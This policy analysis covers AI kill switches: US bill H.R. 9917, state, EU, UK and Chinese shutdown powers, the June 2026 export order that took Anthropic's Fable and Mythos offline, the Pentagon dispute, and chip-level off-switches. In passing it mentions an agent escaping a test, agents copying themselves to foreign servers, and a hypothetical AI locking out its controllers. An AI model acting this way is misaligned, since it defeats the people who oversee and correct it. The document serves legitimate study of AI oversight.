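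In September Trump dismissed calls for guardrails, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article hostile to him that cites AP's reporting. The next day he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies on internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but open to future regulation. Trump seems willing to restrict AI companies case by case but unwilling to accept a law governing when and how he does so.

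Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. His influence grew when House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November. However, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had reached a standstill by late September. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election.

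Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI bill, including bills to mandate kill switches, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

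### California's earlier attempt

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training began, a developer would have needed to be able to fully shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' work. Because the developer's duty began before training, it would have applied even to unreleased models.

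Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the thresholds in H.R. 9917. But thresholds keep the burden off small companies, and the largest developers run the systems that would be hardest to replace during an emergency.

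In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it does not require a kill switch. He issued an executive order on AI in September 2026. Outside a declared emergency, a governor's order can direct state agencies and shape what the state buys, but only legislation can impose a general duty on private developers.

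Congress may also limit what California can do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting if passed as introduced. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, outlined a revised version that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

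### Britain's refusal

The kill-switch amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have created a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government refused it, saying that it "cannot simply turn AI off".

A national shutdown power can be useful without stopping all AI, because some of the machines doing the damage may be within the country. If an agent running in a data centre near London attacked a hospital in Leeds, an order to that site could end the attack, even if identical models kept running in other countries. If the agent were running in Virginia, closing every data centre in Britain would not stop it, and might shut down systems that the hospital needed to recover.

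The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives British ministers a broad power to make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is inadequate. The regulations can prohibit activities or requisition property, so ministers could probably use them to close a data centre. However, officials would have to draft them during the emergency and then defend a use that Parliament did not have in mind in 2004. The amendment would have been more useful as preparation than as a new source of power, because operators could have learned in advance who might give the order, how to confirm that it was genuine and which servers had to stay on.

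### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, already provides powers of this kind, but they come from product-safety law and suit slower-moving problems. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

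National authorities have similar powers over AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system within 15 working days at most. Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means keeping it from reaching the market. A recall comes closer to a kill switch because it can include disabling systems already in use. But the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a model, and neither procedure sets a deadline in hours.

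The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An incident like the one in July would raise much the same question under the Act as under H.R. 9917: whether an agent that has escaped from a test is still part of the test.

Article 14 separately requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets users halt them in a safe state. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The button stops one system in one workplace, while the underlying model remains available to everyone else.

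### What Chinese law allows

China's shutdown powers are spread across several texts, with the most specific in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other government bodies. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. It also requires providers to restrict or cut off users who break the law. Under Article 21, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. For services from abroad, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration ask other agencies to take technical measures, which could include blocking access.

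These measures mainly concern unlawful content and services and do not mention agents that have escaped their operators' control. They also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules therefore do not cover a model used only within a Chinese laboratory, and the American bill may also not cover models used only internally.

In an emergency, Chinese authorities could turn to broader laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as passed in 2016, allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Emergency Response Law lets authorities control equipment and electricity supplies in an area affected by a "social security incident", a category meant mainly for threats to public order. These two laws correspond to the network and power levels of a kill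 switch.

Chinese planners have also begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. China's 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI safety, but it mainly divides responsibilities among the levels of government. The second version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published the same year, makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, but it is guidance and gives nobody the power to order a shutdown. China could probably impose a domestic shutdown with less legal resistance than the US government would face, but neither document sets out a public procedure for doing so.

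### Who should hold the power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu's office cites AI Policy Institute polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down the most powerful systems. But people who support having a switch may still not want the current government, or any government, to control it.

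The vague triggers in H.R. 9917 are a problem. Read literally, its reference to a system that pursues an unintended goal could cover an agent copying itself to foreign servers or a shopping assistant that keeps recommending the wrong shoes. A narrower definition would make overreach less likely, but it might miss failures nobody had foreseen. The bill partly limits overreach by requiring any response to be proportionate, which would make it hard to justify shutting down a model over bad shopping advice. Congress could also require stronger evidence for more severe responses. Officials might suspend a few accounts for several hours on reasonable suspicion, while a full shutdown would require much stronger proof and lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it.

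The fear of political misuse is based on a recent case. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law historically used against foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. A government willing to do this might also use safety as a pretext to shut down a company that had criticised it. Under H.R. 9917, the official who issued a shutdown order would also decide the company's first appeal. The judge's finding shows that courts can restrain the government, but a company could lose many customers before a court ruled.

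Leaving the decision to companies avoids this danger but creates a conflict of interest. The developer loses revenue when it shuts down its model, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on others. The government also has some power to act without a new law, as the export order showed. The choice is therefore partly between a power with written limits and an improvised one, which favours a statute if it includes quick judicial review. The reporting to Congress that H.R. 9917 already requires would also help, although the bill would exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information requests.

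Even a justified shutdown could harm people who depend on the system. H.R. 9917 addresses this by having CISA consider back-up systems and earlier versions, and by requiring companies to warn users where practicable. In a fast emergency there may be no time for a warning. An untested back-up may fail, and an older version of the model may have the same fault. Hospitals and banks would need a way to continue without the model, at least for a while. The bill does not require them to have one, and it does not provide compensation if the government makes a mistake.

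A kill switch could also become a weapon. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), describes a hypothetical AI that changes the passwords on its own servers, locks out its human controllers and attacks air traffic control. That is a reason to place the switch where the AI cannot reach it. But a hacker or hostile state that gained control of a remote switch could shut down every service that relied on the model. H.R. 9917 reduces this risk by letting the government order a shutdown while leaving the controls with the company, which makes it harder for an attacker or an official to shut down a model directly. The government therefore depends on the company to carry out the order, a weakness that the German broadcaster DW pointed out.

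Whoever has legal authority will also need the expertise to use it. CISA might have to judge an alert like the one that OpenAI's staff misread in June, but from outside the company and possibly within hours. Gottheimer has urged Congress to give the agency enough staff and technology for its existing work with hospitals, water systems and electricity grids. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators are seeking more money and staffing protections for the agency. Unless some of those resources go to people who understand frontier models, the Secretary may have to rely on the company's assessment when deciding whether to shut its system down.

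## When one country can switch off AI used in another

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic took two frontier models offline for every customer worldwide because the US Commerce Department had restricted who could use them. The department used export controls, the laws that govern which goods and technologies may leave the country and who may receive them.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

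Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told US officials about a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic considered the weakness minor and kept the model online.

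Accounts of how much notice Anthropic had differ mainly because they start at different points. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, relaying Politico's reporting, describes about 24 hours of discussions. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the legal order came later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company's later account adds that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore had no notice of the order, though it had known for at least four hours that the government wanted the models taken down. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

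Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic described the organisations as American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on giving international partners access to Mythos, the less restricted model, so American organisations got it back first.

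Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls because Anthropic promised to detect and report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

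Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one as broad as the letter to Anthropic. In that letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg.

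The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a German engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. The global shutdown followed from a chain of claims:

1. The model is a technology that export law can control.
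2. Letting people use it over a network counts as exporting it or releasing it to them.
3. A release to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country.
4. Each of these exports needs a licence, and nobody has one yet.
5. Anthropic cannot reliably check its users' nationality as they log in, so it can comply only by closing the models to everyone.

Lawyers mainly dispute whether using a model over a network is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that export controls did not cover remote access to cloud software, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would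 have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. Another theory, from Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted whole models and did not mention particular answers. The weights would be easiest to control under existing law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model.

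The legal grounds were also an odd choice. One concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied states. Four members of the House asked what evidence supported the order and who could restore access in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that the other ground, a power over emerging technologies, requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

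No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore use the same method again. Even a company that expected to win in court would probably comply first, because penalties could begin at once and a lawsuit takes weeks or months.

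The global effect may also have been intentional. After reading the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick and told him the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, nationality gave Commerce a legal route to a shutdown it wanted anyway.

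### What the case proved about hosted models

Lutnick's letter was in effect a shutdown order, and Anthropic carried it out using its kill switch, the technical ability to close the service to every customer.

| Condition | What happened in June | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| Notice in time | Companies reported a weakness two days after release | Spotting an agent that is already doing damage |
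| Technical means | Anthropic closed the models within five hours | Cutting off only some nationalities; stopping a system that resists |
| Authority | Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with | Whether a court would uphold the order |
| Coverage | Access ended on Anthropic's platforms and those of its cloud partners | Stolen weights and copies on other people's machines |
| Reciprocity | No foreign developer had to stop | Whether one would |

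The case is strong evidence that a government can quickly stop a closed model from a developer in its jurisdiction. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable through their cloud services, so the shutdown reached beyond Anthropic's own products. Such an order would not contain a published open-weight model, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

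The shutdown may also have done little to reduce the danger. Anthropic found that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do what Amazon's report described. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but outside cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Even if that was true in June, the government would need to act again whenever a competitor caught up.

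Washington asked one domestic competitor, OpenAI, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Because the model was new, no customer lost a service they already used. OpenAI called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable, and at the start of July GPT-5.6 was still on hold. The administration's new framework for sharing models before release was officially voluntary, but the Anthropic order made refusing look risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the framework. One person familiar with the June order described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

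### Weaponised interdependence

The June case fits well with a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in *Weaponized Interdependence* in 2019. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining a hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that can direct the companies running the hub.

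Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks use to send one another payment messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

Companies like Anthropic are similar hubs. Businesses in many countries build products on the same few models, and every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. The June order is a clear example of the chokepoint effect. A panopticon effect is also beginning to appear, because Anthropic keeps the data of Fable's customers for 30 days to detect misuse and has promised to tell the government about significant patterns it finds. Foreign governments may worry about how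 far such an arrangement could go, although it is far from handing over every customer's conversations.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can check the serial numbers of goods but cannot track software. The June order is a counterexample, because a hosted model has a chokepoint that works better than most physical ones. An exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped to Singapore, but Anthropic could cut off a customer there within hours. R Street's argument is much stronger for weights that people have already downloaded.

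### Would others build AI beyond its reach?

Allied governments responded mainly through diplomacy. At the G7 summit in Evian a few days after the order, they called for global cooperation on safety standards. Some of their companies had lost access to a product because of a dispute between an American company and the US government, and the order had made no exception for allies.

Such a shock could lead countries to seek AI sovereignty, meaning enough control over their own models, data and computing that no foreign government can cut them off. For a shutdown to have this effect, foreign users must expect another cut-off and prefer a weaker or more expensive system to that risk. They must also be able to obtain a system outside American control, and the shutdown must lead them to take steps they would not have taken anyway.

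Foreign customers have good reason to expect another cut-off, because Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls and never published a standard they could use to judge which models were at risk. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and the government had its own reasons to end them. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A customer in Paris or Seoul might reasonably conclude that another shutdown is possible but would probably be short.

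The June shutdown disrupted most customers only moderately because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A company that had built Fable into its products could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, although National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check their contracts, data rules and validation requirements first, and to find every tool that might call a suspended model indirectly. This advice supports keeping a second supplier ready. A country would have a much stronger reason to build its own model if it feared losing all American models at once, for example during a trade war.

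Whether anyone can get beyond the switch's reach depends on what they change. Governments have tried at least three approaches:

- **Contracts.** In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and said it would write this into their contracts. Such a clause is useful if there is time for a lawsuit. It would not have kept Fable running on 12 June, because a private contract does not excuse a company from an export order.
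- **Local hosting.** Keeping data and servers in Europe protects against some foreign demands for information. But the June letter covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. An American developer that ran its model in Frankfurt could still have needed a licence to serve German customers.
- **Domestic models.** In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open-weight model that a Swiss hospital or ministry can run without asking any foreign company. It is much less capable than the leading American models, and its developers trained it on Nvidia chips.

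The EU's plan for "AI gigafactories", announced in February 2025 with a €20 billion fund, would give European developers much more computing power, but they will probably still need American-designed chips. The US government would nevertheless find it harder to stop a European model already running on chips in Europe than to close an API. It could refuse to sell more chips, but that would slow work on the next model and leave the current one running. Some Chinese officials suspect that American chips could also contain off-switches.

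The hardest premise to establish is that the shutdown changes what others would have done. The Microsoft promise, Apertus and the gigafactory plan all came before June 2026, so they cannot be reactions to the order. They show that European governments were already worried about dependence. An earlier reported cut-off may have contributed to that worry. In May 2025 AP reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative. There is much less evidence that the Fable order itself changed what allies buy or build. The most convincing evidence would be cancelled contracts or new public spending that officials explicitly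 attributed to the order.

The history of payment networks suggests that countries often try to build alternatives to systems that others can cut off, but that these efforts often fail. Russia created its own financial messaging system after Western governments threatened to disconnect it from SWIFT in 2014. The system kept domestic messages flowing when SWIFT cut off major Russian banks in 2022, but it never came close to replacing SWIFT for international payments. European governments set up INSTEX in 2019 so that companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. Foreign AI may be easier to replace than SWIFT in one respect, because a domestic model is useful even if no other country adopts it. But models go out of date quickly, so a government would have to pay for a new one every year or two.

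The argument is therefore most convincing for a modest version of AI sovereignty. The June order gave governments and companies a good reason to keep a back-up they can run themselves, probably an open-weight model, for hospitals, public administration and other services that cannot stop. It gave them less reason to give up the best American models for everyday use. A single short shutdown may change little, but repeated ones would make it easier to justify paying for a domestic frontier model. Back-ups also make the switch less useful as a safety measure, because an order to an American company cannot stop them.

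### The Pentagon's dispute with its own supplier

Earlier in 2026 the US government claimed to face the opposite danger, that Anthropic could interfere with a model the military relied on. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

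On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

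The officials' fear of a remote switch appears in the government's risk assessment, which relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment. Officials later abandoned this claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A monitor in Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them, and the monitor could not block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic restricted military use by contract and had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions.

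The government then fell back on the broader claim that it could not trust a company so hostile in the press to ensure the integrity of its models. The judge, Rita Lin, found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage them. The government's own conduct also counted against it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and immediately after the designation his department was still pursuing a contract with the company. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the procurement law it had invoked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory for the company.

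The ruling did not end the dispute, because the Pentagon had made a separate designation under another statute. Anthropic (2026) challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation during its review, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 3 September the government argued that the California ruling had no bearing on this second case, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports.

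A supplier can still cause trouble for a government customer without a remote switch. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards blocked some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court record contains no sign of malice. A supplier might also decline to provide the next version, but the military could keep using its existing model as it aged.

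An allied government worried about a repeat of June might want the same protection as the Pentagon, which is a copy of a leading model on machines that the developer cannot reach. The ally would need the model's weights on its own territory. Weights are what American export law covers most clearly, so Washington could refuse an export licence.

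## Off-switches built into chips

A developer can't switch off a model that a government runs on its own machines, but the government still needs chips, which a foreign company usually designed. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) that reports, limits or stops the chip's use. In principle, it could stop a model whose operator ignored every order to shut it down, whether the operator had stolen the weights or downloaded them legally.

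### Why regulators focus on chips

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, but chips are physical goods that inspectors can count, and the most capable ones are very hard to make. A few companies, led by Nvidia, design the specialised AI chips called accelerators. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A rule binding a few designers would therefore cover most new AI hardware, though not the chips that Chinese companies design for themselves.

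American interest in built-in controls grew largely out of export enforcement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers get around the rules. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips reached China this way in 2024, which would be roughly a tenth of China's capacity for training AI. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

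Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out an influential early version of the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They pointed out that widely sold chips already had many of the necessary functions. An iPhone's chip blocks unauthorised apps, for example, and Google remotely checks the chips in its data centres for signs of compromise. But these functions would need much stronger protection against tampering before a government could rely on them against a hostile owner.

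### Licences that expire

The design closest to a true off-switch is a chip that needs regular permission to keep working:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores in it the licence issuer's public key, a code for checking the issuer's digital signatures.
2. The issuer signs a licence for that chip, valid for a set time or a set number of calculations.
3. The operator loads the licence. The firmware checks the signature and starts counting down.
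4. If the count reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The issuer can stop the chip by withholding the next licence, so it does not need to send a command that an uncooperative operator could block. A reader commenting on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) pointed out that ordinary remote management would not work in a Chinese server farm that blocks outside connections. Depending on its default setting, the technology would either do nothing or disable the chip. An expiring licence is designed to disable the chip by default, so the operator cannot avoid a shutdown by disconnecting the chip from the network.

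The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works. If every chip has a 30-day licence and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, an issuer that refuses all renewals will stop half the chips within 15 days and the last after 30. That would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. One-hour licences would be fast enough, but then an outage of a few hours at the issuer would also stop every chip. Expiring licences are therefore better suited to a long ban than to an emergency.

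### Location from signal delay

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be at most *vt*/2 away. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and both the network and the chip take time to process the message.

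The method can only prove that a chip is near a server, because a dishonest operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the reply arrive early. A cautious regulator would allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light, and raise the distance limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. Even with that limit, a chip that answered a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could not be on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away. A server near a border needs a much faster reply to rule out a chip on the other side. In Hanoi, about 140 km from China, the reply would have to arrive within roughly 0.9 milliseconds. More servers narrow down the chip's location, because it must be within the permitted distance of each one.

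Location checks could be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods and found signal-delay checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. They concluded that the best system would probably combine signal-delay checks with a small number of inspections. CSET also discussed the debate in its autumn 2026 piece *Should We Track AI Chips?*

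A location check does not disable a chip by itself, but the issuer of an expiring licence could refuse to renew it for a chip that failed the check. Location also reveals little about who is using the chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user's identity and the purpose of its use as separate things to verify. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips, and a dangerous agent can run on chips that are where their owner said they were.

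### Limits on linking chips

The interconnect limits mentioned earlier could be built into the chips before sale. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests selling AI chips in fixed sets. In one version, each chip would hold cryptographic keys for recognising the other chips in its set. It would exchange data with them at full speed and with everything else only slowly, so a buyer could not easily join many small sets into one large training cluster. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), controlling these links could also help protect model weights from unauthorised access.

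These limits would mainly obstruct training. A finished model that fits within one set would run normally, and an operator could run a separate copy on every set. The limits could therefore delay a rival's next model without stopping an agent that had already escaped.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Companies already track some AI chips. Google tracks its own chips in its data centres, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In late 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that estimated a chip's location partly from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. Nvidia now offers customers a tracking service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. TecnoAndroid's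 *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes this program as read-only, so it can report on a chip but cannot stop it.

Until recently participation was mostly voluntary. In early November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is fewer than a single very large data centre can hold. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will apply or exactly how audits will verify location.

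The evidence for a working off-switch is much weaker. In April 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superhuman AI, announced that his organisation had prototyped hardware controls that could contain AI models and shut them down. He argues in the institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that if a non-profit could do this, Nvidia could surely do it at scale. The statement includes no test results. A switch that works when the owner cooperates would be a useful demonstration, but the difficult test is whether it still works when a determined owner tries to remove it.

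The most ambitious design would allow a chip's rules to be changed after it leaves the factory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that monitors the accelerator and enforces agreed rules, and enclosing both in a case that protects against tampering. The work was commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. The second processor might block one type of job while letting others continue, whereas a fixed switch can only stop the chip. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes options ranging from new chip designs to hardware retrofits and changes in firmware or software. One would repurpose the component that connects an accelerator to the network.

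| Mechanism | Stage in early December 2026 | Could it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In commercial use | No |
| Location or inventory checks required by US law | In a bill before Congress | No |
| Future of Life Institute's off-switch | Prototype, according to its makers | Yes, according to its makers |
| Expiring licences | Proposal | Yes, when the licence runs out |
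| Chips sold in fixed sets | Proposal | No, but they would hinder large training runs |
| Flexible guarantees | Proposal | Yes, if the rules provided for it |

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export rules. The US government had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April, and only two weeks before the summons it had agreed to let them resume. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

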